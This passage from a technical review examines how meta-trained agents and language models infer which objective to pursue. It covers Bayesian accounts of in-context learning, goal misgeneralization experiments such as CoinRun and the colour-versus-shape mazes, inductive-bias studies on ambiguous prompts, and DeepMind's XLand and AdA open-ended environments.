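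The agent's choice also depends on the size of the rewards. Suppose the opening episode still gives a reward of 1 under either rule, but each later cube in a cube lifetime gives 20. The expected reward is now 0.9 for the ball and 0.1 × 20 = 2 for the cube, so the agent goes to the cube, although its posterior for the yellow rule is still 90%. It prefers the cube whenever a cube's reward is above 9. A penalty can have the same effect. If the cube's reward were still 1 but touching the ball in a cube lifetime gave −10, the expected reward would be 0.9 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 for the ball and 0.1 for the cube.

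This agent chooses the cube because missing one would lose it more reward, but an observer who saw only the choice would say it had inferred that it should pursue cubes. This makes it hard to infer an agent's posterior from its behaviour, and it gives designers a reason to watch reward sizes as well as task frequencies. For a single choice between the two objects, doubling the reward in the cube lifetimes favours the cube as much as doubling the odds of a cube lifetime.

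Ortega and colleagues point out that an agent maximising average reward ignores how widely its results vary, so its strategy can be brittle if the training tasks misrepresent the real ones. One remedy they mention is to adjust how often each task appears during training, based on how well the agent does.

### Small networks that reach the optimum

Training could fall short of the ideal. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using 14 problems simple enough to have known Bayes-optimal solutions. Ten were prediction problems, such as the coin, and four were bandits with two machines. Each lifetime lasted 20 steps. The researchers trained ten agents, all small recurrent networks, on each problem.

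The trained networks' predictions were almost identical to the Bayes-optimal ones, and on the bandits the networks earned almost the same reward as a Bayes-optimal agent. This also held over lifetimes of 30 steps, longer than any in training. Networks from different training runs behaved differently at first and then converged on the same behaviour, as the theory predicts. For the bandits, though, Mikulik and colleagues could compare only rewards, because several different policies can be equally good.

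The researchers also compared the internal states of the two kinds of agent. A Bayes-optimal coin predictor only needs to store how many heads and tails it has seen. The researchers trained a second network to translate the meta-learned agent's memory into these counts, and the translated memory led to the same predictions. Translating in the other direction worked less well, probably because the agent's memory holds more than it needs. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave the network in different states. Some of this evidence is weak, since on the bandit tasks even untrained networks had memories that were easy to translate. A random recurrent network tends to keep a distinct trace of every history, so the outputs need to match as well.

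The match no longer held when the memory was too small. Mikulik and colleagues replaced the recurrent memory with a window that showed only the last few steps, and performance dropped sharply. Widening the window to the whole lifetime restored nearly all of it in some problems but not in others. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) deliberately imposes a limit of this kind by training agents to trade reward against the number of bits needed to implement their learning algorithm.

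These were toy problems, and Duan and colleagues' RL² agent had already performed worse than the Gittins index with 50 machines. Mikulik and colleagues say that their result applies when the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it. These conditions may not hold for harder tasks.

### When the list of training tasks is short

Each coin in those experiments was a new draw from a smooth distribution. A real training set is a finite list of tasks, and the derivation, taken strictly, implies that an agent should treat any task not on the list as impossible. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested whether transformers do this.

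A task in the experiment is a hidden vector w of eight numbers. Each example consists of an input x and an output y, which is w·x plus noise, and the transformer has to predict the output for a new input after seeing up to 15 examples. The researchers trained the transformer only on a list of vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and they varied the length of the list from run to run.

This gives two candidate priors. The first allows only the vectors on the list. The best prediction then comes from a weighted average of them, with each vector's weight falling exponentially with its squared error on the examples so far. A transformer that used this prior would reach the lowest possible training loss. The second, broader prior allows any vector from the bell curve, and the best prediction then comes from ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line that favours small coefficients.

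With up to about 64 vectors on the list, the transformer behaved as though those were the only possible vectors, predicting well on them and badly on new ones. With longer lists, it moved towards ridge regression. Training on more examples of each vector strengthened its reliance on the list until the list reached a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 vectors. Above that threshold, more training moved the transformer towards ridge regression, even though this left its training loss higher than it could have been.

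Raventós and colleagues considered whether the networks were undertrained, but giving a smaller model four times as much training did not move the threshold. They also considered whether the transformer stored the listed vectors only approximately, but it did better on new vectors than a Bayesian predictor with an optimally blurred version of the list. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold, and making a small model wider or deeper raised it.

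The yellow-cube agent was trained on only two rules, so the frequency of each rule in training should determine its prior, if results from an experiment on regression apply to an agent choosing objects. An agent trained on tens of thousands of varied tasks may also give weight to objectives it never met in training. Designers generally want this, since it lets the agent learn something new. But it also means they can't work out the agent's prior by counting its training tasks, because part of the prior comes from the network and the training method.

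### How quickly evidence overturns the prior

A little evidence can overcome a lopsided prior if it favours the less common rule. Suppose the yellow-cube agent gets a series of clues, each twice as likely under the cube rule as under the yellow rule. The odds start at 9 to 1 for yellow, and each clue halves them. After four clues they are 9 to 16, so the cube rule is more likely. If the cube rule had come up in only one training lifetime in a thousand, it would have taken ten clues to make it the more likely rule.

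Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, prove a bound on how far a Bayes-optimal predictor's posterior is, on average, from the true task after T examples. The part of the bound that depends on the prior is proportional to log(1/p)/T, where p is the prior weight of the true task. Rare tasks therefore take longer to identify, but reducing the prior a hundredfold, from 10% to 0.1%, only triples this term. If the prior is zero, the error no longer shrinks to zero.

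Azizian and Hasan conclude that designers who want an agent to cope with unusual tasks should train it on a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme tasks are fairly common. The network then needs more training tasks before it generalises reliably. In their regression experiments, transformers with heavy-tailed training did best on tasks far from the centre of the distribution and slightly worse near it, and the advantage disappeared when there were few training tasks.

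Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split the error of an in-context predictor into two parts. The "Bayes gap" is the difference between the trained network and the Bayes-optimal predictor. It shrinks with more training, and their bound on it depends mainly on the number of training prompts multiplied by prompt length. The "posterior variance" is the uncertainty that remains given the evidence, and more training doesn't reduce it. They also prove that uncertainty about the type of task falls exponentially with the number of examples. In a test on a mixture of linear and nonlinear regression, a GPT-2-style transformer closely followed the Bayes-optimal prediction. After a few examples, it did nearly as well as a predictor given the type in advance.

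The exponential result assumes that each new example favours, on average, the true type of task over every wrong type by at least some fixed amount. Yellow cubes favour neither rule, so the amount is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. All the remaining uncertainty is in the posterior variance. A bigger network with more training on the same tasks would come closer to the Bayes-optimal response to 90:10 odds, but it would still go to the ball when the user wanted cubes.

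Another way to change the prior is through the prompt. Ordinary training fixes one prior in the weights, where it can't be changed without retraining. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) instead trained a transformer on many different priors. Each prompt began with 20 small datasets from tasks that shared a prior, followed by examples from the target task. The transformer learned to infer the prior from the earlier datasets. Its predictions closely matched those of a much slower statistical method that had the same data and the correct equations. On priors outside the training range, the transformer did better than that method as long as the target task had few examples.

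In the yellow cube case, this would mean showing the agent records of the same user's earlier lifetimes. If cubes had earned the reward in most of them, the agent could favour the cube even though the current lifetime's evidence is evenly balanced. But the agent would need to have trained with users whose habits varied, and that variety would set its starting assumptions about a new user.

### Do in-context agents sample from a posterior?

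Much of this evidence comes from studies of prediction, but Chen, Du and colleagues (October 2026) tested agents that choose actions in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* They studied the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which trains on histories from many tasks, each labelled with the best action for its task. When a history leaves the task uncertain, the network's best prediction gives each action its posterior probability of being the right label. Drawing an action from these probabilities is posterior sampling. According to earlier theory, DPT does exactly this if the network is expressive enough and has unlimited data. In the yellow-cube task, an ideal DPT agent would go to the ball with probability 0.9, while an ideal RL² agent would always go there.

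Chen and colleagues derived two conditions that any posterior sampler has to meet:

- **Sufficient-statistic invariance.** In a simple bandit, the posterior depends only on how often the agent has played each machine and how much each has paid in total. Two histories with the same totals must therefore produce the same action probabilities.
- **The martingale property.** If the model imagines how the history might continue, according to its own predictions, its action probabilities after those continuations must average out to its present ones. The yellow-cube sampler gives the ball 0.9 now. After one more visible reward it will give the ball either 1, with probability 0.9, or 0, with probability 0.1, and the average is still 0.9.

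To test invariance, the researchers took histories from 5,000 randomly drawn tasks and altered them without changing the totals. They either sorted each history from lowest to highest reward or replaced each machine's rewards with their average plus noise that summed to zero. The martingale test requires a model that predicts rewards. DPT can't, so they built two variants that can. DPT′ predicts the best action and its reward, and GDPT predicts the next action and reward in an expert's log. For each test they generated 5,000 continuations from one starting history. The tasks were three kinds of bandit, with histories of up to 500 steps.

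DPT, DPT′ and GDPT failed every invariance test. For DPT, the p-value, the probability of seeing so large an average discrepancy by chance, was never higher than 0.00023 and was often below 10⁻³⁰⁰. DPT′ also failed every martingale test, and GDPT failed all but two, which had p-values of 0.099 and 0.094. Chen and colleagues then rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that the order of a history couldn't affect the output. Sorting then made no difference, but both networks still failed when the researchers replaced the rewards, and DPT′ still failed the martingale tests. Language models seem to have the same problem. In 2024, Falck and colleagues, from whom Chen and colleagues borrowed the martingale test, found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral violated the martingale property.

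These results rule out exact posterior sampling in the networks tested, but they are weaker evidence of how far the networks deviate from it. With 5,000 samples, a test can detect very small deviations, so a tiny p-value doesn't mean a large error. A history sorted by reward is also unlike almost anything in training, so a network might handle it oddly and still do well on ordinary histories. In the Gaussian bandits, GDPT failed the tests but earned about as much reward as Thompson sampling.

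The martingale test is also the wrong test for an agent that maximises reward. The Bayes-optimal yellow-cube agent goes to the ball with probability 1 now, and after seeing one more reward it will go there with an average probability of 0.9. It therefore violates the martingale property while applying Bayes' rule perfectly. But GDPT's performance weakens one kind of evidence for the Bayesian account. If an agent can earn near-optimal rewards without the right probabilities, then the bandit rewards that Mikulik and colleagues measured can't establish that their agents had the right probabilities.

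When an agent chooses between two objectives, moderate errors in their probabilities often don't change its choice. An agent that acts as though the yellow rule has a probability of 0.8 or 0.97 still goes to the ball, just as it would at 0.9. The errors matter when the probabilities, weighted by the stakes, are nearly equal. In those cases, the training frequencies are a poor guide to what a particular network will do.

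The account can't predict which rule the agent will pursue if training never distinguished the two, because there are no separate frequencies to compare. Pursuing either rule is Bayes-optimal, so the choice depends on the network's inductive biases.

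## Which features decide between rules that fit equally well

When two rules, such as "yellow things" and "cubes", fit the training data equally well, the agent's choice between them depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some rules over others.

In the outer loop, inductive bias helps to fix a goal in the network's weights. In the inner loop, it affects which rule the trained network settles on after reading a few examples. These two biases can differ even within one network, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022) reports that transformers trained on artificial stimuli mostly applied rules when they drew on their weights, but compared new cases with individual examples when they drew on their context. Transformers trained on natural language applied rules in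 context too, and larger models did so more. Consistent with the result for artificial stimuli, *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports that very small networks memorised the information in their context instead of learning the rule, however the researchers encoded that information.

### A coin, a corner and a yellow line

The best-known experiments on goals in the weights are in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the source of the CoinRun result. Its agents have no memory and don't adapt to new tasks, so their behaviour reflects only the outer loop. The CoinRun agents that ran to the end of the level missed the coin slightly less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible, so they didn't ignore it completely. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made agents go for it far more reliably.

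In a second experiment, a mouse learned to run to the upper right corner of a maze, where the cheese always was. The researchers then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. These agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, so their bias outweighed some evidence that the corner was an imperfect guide.

The third experiment tested colour against shape. The agent trained in mazes where the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Leike's example of the yellow star and the red gem seems to be this experiment with different objects.

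The researchers expected agents to learn whichever goal was easier to learn. A goal might be easier because it depends on simpler features, suits the network's biases, or gives more frequent feedback. This explanation is plausible for CoinRun, where the end of the level was always in the same direction, but it is harder to say why "yellow" should be easier to learn than "line".

### How the agents detected yellow

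Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to investigate this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They noticed that the original experiment shrank each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent received it, which made lines disappear about 50% of the time and gems about 20%. They built a simpler maze in which both objects stayed visible and were exactly the same yellow, then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Most of these agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several navigated well and had no preference.

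When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain this change, because neither line is yellow.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's explanation depends on how computers store colour. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel. In the green channel, a green line has the same values as the yellow line from training, so an agent that uses this channel goes to the line. In the red channel, a green line has a value of zero and the yellow gem is bright, so an agent that uses this channel goes to the gem. They conclude that the agents learned to detect the goal through a particular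 colour channel, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary.

The evidence for this is good but incomplete. When 100 new agents were trained on plain black backgrounds, they split about evenly between preferring a red line and a green line. An agent's preference between these lines explained 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line, so something else was also involved. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. The same training procedure can therefore produce agents with different goals, and results from testing one agent may not apply to another.

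### Consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects in small mazes, looking for patterns across many training histories. The 12 possible goals combined three colours with four shapes. Twelve agents trained on one goal each, and the other 96 started as copies of these and then trained on a second goal. Brown and Young tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that had never belonged to a goal.

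Agents' choices between unfamiliar objects were mostly consistent, though nothing in training required this. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, much like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores set the probability of choosing one object over the other. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in an average of 89.73% of cases. This average covers about 300 agents, including others they trained with a decoy object in the maze.

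Shape usually mattered more than colour, but this depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of any feature.

Early goals persisted through later training. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still pursued blue things and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the first also affected what the agent learned from the second. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red even more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. It could already reach the new goal by pursuing red, so it had less to gain from learning about crosses.

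### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences is called latent policy gradients. It simulates an agent's training with a model that has ten adjustable numbers, compared with 4.8 million weights in the real network. It works as follows:

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape. The object's own colour and shape get a 1, and the rest get a 0.
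2. Give the object the value v = φ·Sw. Here w is the list of adjustable numbers, and S is a table that captures how easily the network learns each feature and how learning about one feature affects the others.
3. Let the simulated agent reach a lone goal with probability eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ), and adjust w step by step to raise this probability. A bonus for randomness, with weight τ, stops v from growing for ever. At convergence, v = 1/τ.
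4. If there is a second goal, repeat step 3 for that goal, starting from the w that the first goal produced.

Training on a goal φ moves w only in the direction Sᵀφ. The value of another object φ′ therefore changes in proportion to φ′·SSᵀφ, which measures how similarly the network treats the two objects. Brown and Young estimated S from the agents' choices. In their similarity table, the score of a feature with itself is 8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for a diamond, so crosses have the strongest effect on what the agent learns.

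The table below applies their formula to their fitted numbers. All values start at zero, and the final value of a goal is scaled to 1.

| Training history | Value of red | Value of a cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | −0.14 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 |

After training on the red diamond, the simulated agent gives the red cross a value of 0.56 − 0.14 = 0.42. Only 0.58 is left to learn, and part of that also goes to red. The value of a cross ends at 0.25, compared with 0.67 after training on the red cross alone. Brown and Young saw this effect in the real agents.

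With one set of 57 fitted parameters for all agents, the method predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, or 79.0% after adjusting for attempts in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.3% and 71.7%. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full method, so which goals an agent had trained on mattered more than their order. Parameters fitted only to agents trained on one goal also predicted the choices of agents trained on two, with about half the error of a uniform guess.

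The experiment used one type of network in one simple kind of maze, with a single random seed for each training history. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found variation between seeds, so the predictions for individual agents may be less reliable than the averages suggest.

### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

Brown and Young attribute the strong influence of shape to a known bias of convolutional networks, the standard type of neural network for images. But the agents that preferred the yellow gem also had convolutional networks, so this bias can't be the whole explanation.

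The vanishing lines probably contributed. If an agent often can't see the line, it has less opportunity to learn about the line's shape. However, most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents still preferred the gem to the red line when both were always visible.

Differences in colour and shape may account for the rest. Yellow uses two colour channels and shares one with red, whereas Brown and Young's red, blue and green use one channel each. Their shapes also varied a great deal in strength, and an agent trained on a red diamond favoured colour just as the earlier agents had. Testing a cross against a colour can easily give a different result from testing a diagonal line against a colour. This explanation is tentative because no one seems to have changed these factors one at a time, but the results rule out a general preference for colour or for shape across agents like these.

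### Sixteen examples that fit two rules

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested which rule language models follow when the examples in a prompt fit more than one. In one of their prompts, eight positive film reviews had the label 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews had the label 0, so the label could stand for either sentiment or topic. They asked the model to label texts on which the two rules disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews, and counted how often it followed each rule. Each experiment used 1,200 such texts, and a score of 50% meant no preference.

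Two versions of GPT-3 strongly favored sentiment over most alternatives, including the length of the review and whether it contained the word "food". These were Davinci, the base model, and text-davinci-002, which had further training to follow instructions. Neither clearly favored whether a comment was toxic over which group of people it mentioned, or the reverse.

The models differed when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, the labels also matched the genre of the text, which was either government documents or fiction. Davinci's answers followed genre in 87.9% of the test cases and text-davinci-002's in 28.7%. Si and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002's instruction training may have included similar tasks, making it more likely to judge whether the sentence follows, as the task usually requires.

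They then tried four ways to make the models use a particular feature: adding an instruction that named the feature, replacing the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful ones such as "short" and "long", adding a brief explanation to each example, and replacing half of the examples with ones that fitted only the intended rule. The table gives the average results when the intended rule was the less usual one, based on a feature such as length or genre.

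| Change to the prompt | Davinci followed the intended rule | text-davinci-002 followed the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Instruction | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Meaningful labels | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Explanations | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Eight distinguishing examples | 65.5% | 51.6% |

The last row is the most surprising. Text-davinci-002 followed the intended rule only about half the time when given eight distinguishing examples, even though one is enough to rule out the wrong rule if the labels are reliable.

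Instructions had no effect on Davinci on average but helped text-davinci-002 considerably, though the effect varied by feature. Telling text-davinci-002 to judge by genre raised its score from 28.7% to 70.7%, but telling it to judge by whether the two sentences shared the same words lowered its score from 39.2% to 35.4%. Si and colleagues found that it was hard to make either model use features unrelated to meaning, such as length and shared words.

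### People and models on the same ambiguous tasks

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, gave similar problems to people as well as models. Their benchmark, AmbiBench, uses short sentences, each with two relevant features. For instance, "The researcher is in the museum" mentions a human and an indoor location, and the label X or Y could depend on either. There are six such features, in three pairs.

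In the first test, each participant saw two labelled examples and an instruction that either named the relevant feature or withheld it. When the instruction withheld it, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as expected from guessing. The one exception was that people scored 100% when the label depended on whether the sentence contained a negation, even though the examples fitted another feature equally well. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stands out to people, which would make this a human inductive bias. When the instruction named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks. Of the models, only text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, both large and trained with human feedback, came close.

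The second test provided up to 20 examples, enough to identify the relevant feature. Text-davinci-002 did better than the people, but every model did considerably worse than an ideal learner that answers correctly as soon as the examples show which feature matters.

Tamkin and colleagues then fine-tuned Davinci on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks. The fine-tuned model matched text-davinci-002 on the other two tasks. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied did not help. So a model can learn to use examples to tell two rules apart, even on new tasks, but in this experiment it needed training on tasks where two rules were possible.

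Both of these studies used GPT-3-generation models, and nobody seems to have directly repeated either on current models, so their percentages are now mainly of historical interest. Newer work on related problems suggests that the biases persist. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to choose the most common reading of an ambiguous sentence, and that instruction training makes them more likely to settle on a single reading. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), researchers gave models several examples of a rule, one of them corrupted. The researchers speculate that the models represent both the true and the corrupted rule internally but sometimes fail to settle on the true one.

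### Do agents prefer the simplest objective?

Researchers often predict that an agent will adopt the simplest objective that fits its evidence. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence for this in *In-Context Occam's Razor*. They trained a transformer on sequences of symbols from two kinds of random process. In an order-1 Markov chain, the next symbol depends only on the last one, while in an order-3 chain it depends on the last three. Every order-1 chain is a special case of an order-3 chain, so an order-1 sequence fits both kinds of rule. The transformer correctly used only the last symbol for order-1 sequences and the last three for order-3 sequences.

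Deora and colleagues also gave GPT-4 examples of bit strings that fitted two rules, either copying the first bit or taking the majority of the second, fourth and fifth bits. GPT-4 consistently copied the first bit.

They explain the preference in Bayesian terms. With three symbols, an order-1 chain has 3 sets of next-symbol probabilities to specify and an order-3 chain has 27. The order-3 family therefore spreads its probability over a much wider variety of sequences and gives less to any particular sequence that an order-1 chain would also explain. Since training included both families equally often, the order-1 family is more probable when both fit equally well. This kind of simplicity depends on the training tasks. If a transformer were trained only on order-3 chains, nothing in its training would lead it to treat order-1 chains as a separate, simpler family.

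*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) found a weaker preference when models had to generate the explanations themselves. The models were given descriptions of invented worlds with some facts missing and asked for hypotheses to explain a set of observations. Suppose David and Brian are sorples, all sorples are gompers, Angela is a gomper, and David, Brian and Angela are all rainy. The best hypothesis is that all gompers are rainy. A model could also answer that all sorples are rainy and that Angela is rainy, which explains the same observations but needs two hypotheses.

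With one missing fact and a simple world, the models generally found the simplest answer more than 80% of the time. With several missing facts, most models fell from above 80% to below 50% when the world gained one more level of categories. The reasoning models GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than Llama 3 70B, and in simple worlds their hypotheses often explained nearly everything. But they found the simplest explanation less often than a valid one. These results are evidence about the models' ability to find simple explanations more than about their preference for them, because the sample prompts in Sun and Saparov's paper ask only for hypotheses that explain the observations.

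To test the prediction about agents, we need to measure simplicity before seeing what the agent does. We could count the words in a rule, but this doesn't match people's judgements very well. Sun and Saparov instead calculated how many times, on average, each hypothesis in a set helps to explain an observation, and divided this by the average for the best possible set. If five hypotheses do this 10 times in total (an average of 2) and the best three do it 9 times (an average of 3), the score is 2/3. Human judges choosing among three explanations agreed with this measure 79% of the time, and with a measure based on length only 51% of the time. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) also raises the possibility that people have no strong preference for shorter rules.

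A rule's length does no better at predicting what models do. "Does the review end with an exclamation mark?" is much simpler to state and program than "Is the review positive?", yet GPT-3 strongly preferred sentiment to punctuation.

Another option is to measure simplicity by how much of the input a rule needs. An agent can detect colour from a single pixel, but it has to compare several pixels to detect a shape. This measure predicts the preference for the yellow gem, but it also predicts that agents in Brown and Young's mazes would usually favour colour, when in fact they usually favoured shape.

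*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (2024) offers a measure of simplicity that depends on the learner. It shows that the usual training loss for next-item prediction equals the compressed length of the data when the learner encodes each item using what it has learned from the earlier ones. A rule is then simple if the learner predicts well after only a few examples of it. On this measure, sentiment may well be simpler than punctuation for a model trained on a vast amount of human writing, and a cross may be simpler than a diamond for a particular image network.

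The most useful meaning of "simple" is probably "easy for the network", but then the prediction that networks prefer simple rules is circular unless someone measures what a network finds easy before testing what it prefers. Brown and Young came close to this when they used agents with one goal to predict the choices of agents with two. There is no comparable method yet for the language models in these studies, and Si and colleagues say they can't explain how GPT-3's preferences arose from its training data. To find out which of two rules such a model will follow, a user has to try it on cases where the rules give different answers.

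## Open-ended environments: stated goals, hidden rules and hidden goals

An open-ended environment is a simulated world that can generate far more tasks than any agent could practise, so nearly every task the agent meets after training is new to it. Agents that do well in such worlds are the strongest examples of fast adaptation, but they are evidence that an agent can work out a new objective for itself only if they had to infer the goal. In DeepMind's best-known worlds, the agent receives its goal in coded form and has to find out how to reach it. In newer environments, the agent has to infer the goal as well.

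### Goals written as formulas

DeepMind built XLand, a family of simulated 3D worlds, to train agents on many different games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) defines an XLand task as a world, a goal for each player, and the behaviour of any other players. Goals are built from predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the scene, such as "the purple sphere is near the opponent". A goal joins predicates with "and" to make an option, and joins options with "or", as in "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it".

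Let φᵢⱼ(s) be 1 if predicate j of option i is true in state s, and 0 if it is false. The reward in state s is then

r(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s).

The minimum over an option's predicates is 1 only if all of them are true, and the maximum over the options is 1 if at least one option has a minimum of 1. The agent earns this reward at every time step, so it does best by reaching its goal quickly and keeping it satisfied.

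At each step, the agent receives an image, some facts about its own body, and its coded goal. It sees neither its reward nor the other players' goals. Like Leike's rewardless agents, it therefore needs its own way to recognise success, so it has to learn during training which scenes earn reward under each goal. Stooke and colleagues report that the trained agent would experiment until it recognised that it had reached a rewarding state. After training on 700,000 games, it earned some reward on every held-out task that people could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

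The formula removes most of the ambiguity about the objective. The remaining ambiguity is in the code itself, because the agent learns what a symbol such as "near" means only from the training tasks. If objects near each other in training had always been touching too, the agent could have learned either meaning. XLand's random layouts make that coincidence unlikely.

### Rules the agent has to discover

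*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) introduced XLand 2.0, an extension of XLand used to train AdA, the agent that can improve after a single episode of expert play. XLand 2.0 adds production rules, each consisting of a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, and a list of objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects in the condition disappear and the listed ones appear. If the list is empty, nothing replaces them. With these rules, the environment can produce at least 10⁴⁰ different tasks.

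AdA receives its goal as six numbers. They give the predicate, whether it is negated, and the shape and colour of each of the two objects. The environment never hides these numbers, but it often hides some of the production rules, in one of three ways:

- **The whole rule.** The player learns that a rule exists, but not its condition or its products.
- **An object.** A particular object is replaced by a number wherever it occurs in the rules, so the player can tell two hidden objects apart without knowing what they are.
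- **The predicate.** The player learns which objects a rule involves, but not whether they have to touch, be near each other, or meet some other condition.

The program that generates tasks works backwards from the goal:

1. It draws a goal at random.
2. It adds a chain of production rules that the player must trigger in order to make the objects in the goal.
3. It places the objects needed for the start of the chain in the world, along with up to ten distractors.
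4. It adds dead-end rules, which use up distractors or necessary objects and produce only more distractors.
5. It chooses at random which parts of the rules to hide.

Because of the dead ends, an agent that combines everything it finds may make the task impossible for the rest of the episode. The world resets after each episode, but AdA keeps its memory. A training lifetime has one to six episodes of 10 to 40 seconds each, and AdA can see how many episodes are left and its reward from the previous step.

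In a test task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the goal is to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule creates it, and another destroys objects that the player needs. With one or two episodes, AdA tries different combinations until it finds the solution or reaches a dead end. With more episodes, it gathers the right objects and combines them more efficiently. By the eighth episode, its score is close to that of a copy fine-tuned on the test tasks.

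Here AdA is inferring from ambiguous evidence how to reach its goal, not what the goal is. An observer who saw it combine the wrong pair of objects might think it was pursuing something other than the black cube, but its goal has been the same throughout.

### A curriculum that changes the prior

Most randomly generated tasks are too hard or too easy to learn from, so the Adaptive Agents Team tried two ways of selecting better ones. No-op filtering compares AdA's score on a new task with the score of a policy that does nothing, and keeps the task only if the two scores meet certain conditions. Prioritised level replay trains the agent on an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, which is the reward a policy loses compared with the best policy for that task. It regularly tests new tasks to see if any should replace the lowest-ranked one in the archive. It uses only the regret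 estimate for the last episode of a lifetime, because the aim is to find tasks that AdA still does badly on after it has had time to adapt.

Both methods worked much better than sampling tasks uniformly. Prioritised level replay did best, especially when the agent had many episodes. The selected tasks also became more complex during training, without anyone setting this as a target.

Since task frequencies act as the agent's prior, a curriculum of this kind keeps changing that prior. The designers chose the generator and the selection rule, but not the resulting mix of tasks. The changing prior mainly affects AdA's guesses about hidden rules, since AdA observes the goal directly. A test task called Spacer Tool may show the effect. The player has to use one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. People could solve the task, but AdA couldn't.

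### Thirty tasks and a hundred people

The Adaptive Agents Team wrote 30 single-player test tasks by hand and gave them to AdA and to 100 people. The people first practised on 23 easier tasks to learn the controls and the kinds of rule they would meet. Because people can't forget a task and start again, each person attempted each task only once, with a fixed number of episodes (one, two, three, five or eight). Each combination of task and number of episodes averaged about 19 attempts.

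AdA's median score rose with the number of episodes about as steeply as the human median, or more steeply. The absolute scores are harder to compare because players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, and because AdA solved some tasks that no player solved and that probably demanded fine control. The team also measured all scores against a fine-tuned copy of AdA, and published a second comparison that adjusts for systematic differences between players and AdA. These problems don't much affect the claim that AdA adapts on a human timescale, because that claim depends on how steeply the scores rise.

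The screen showed the human players their goal, their score and any rules that weren't hidden. Neither they nor AdA had to infer an objective. The comparison is good evidence that a meta-trained agent can discover how an unfamiliar world works about as quickly as a person can, but it doesn't show which of two objectives AdA would pursue if the evidence fitted both.

It is also unclear whether AdA follows the stated goal or the reward. In XLand, the agent gets a reward if and only if the stated goal is satisfied, so following either leads to the same behaviour in every task. To tell which one AdA follows, an experiment would have to state one goal and reward AdA for achieving another.

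### When the goal is hidden too

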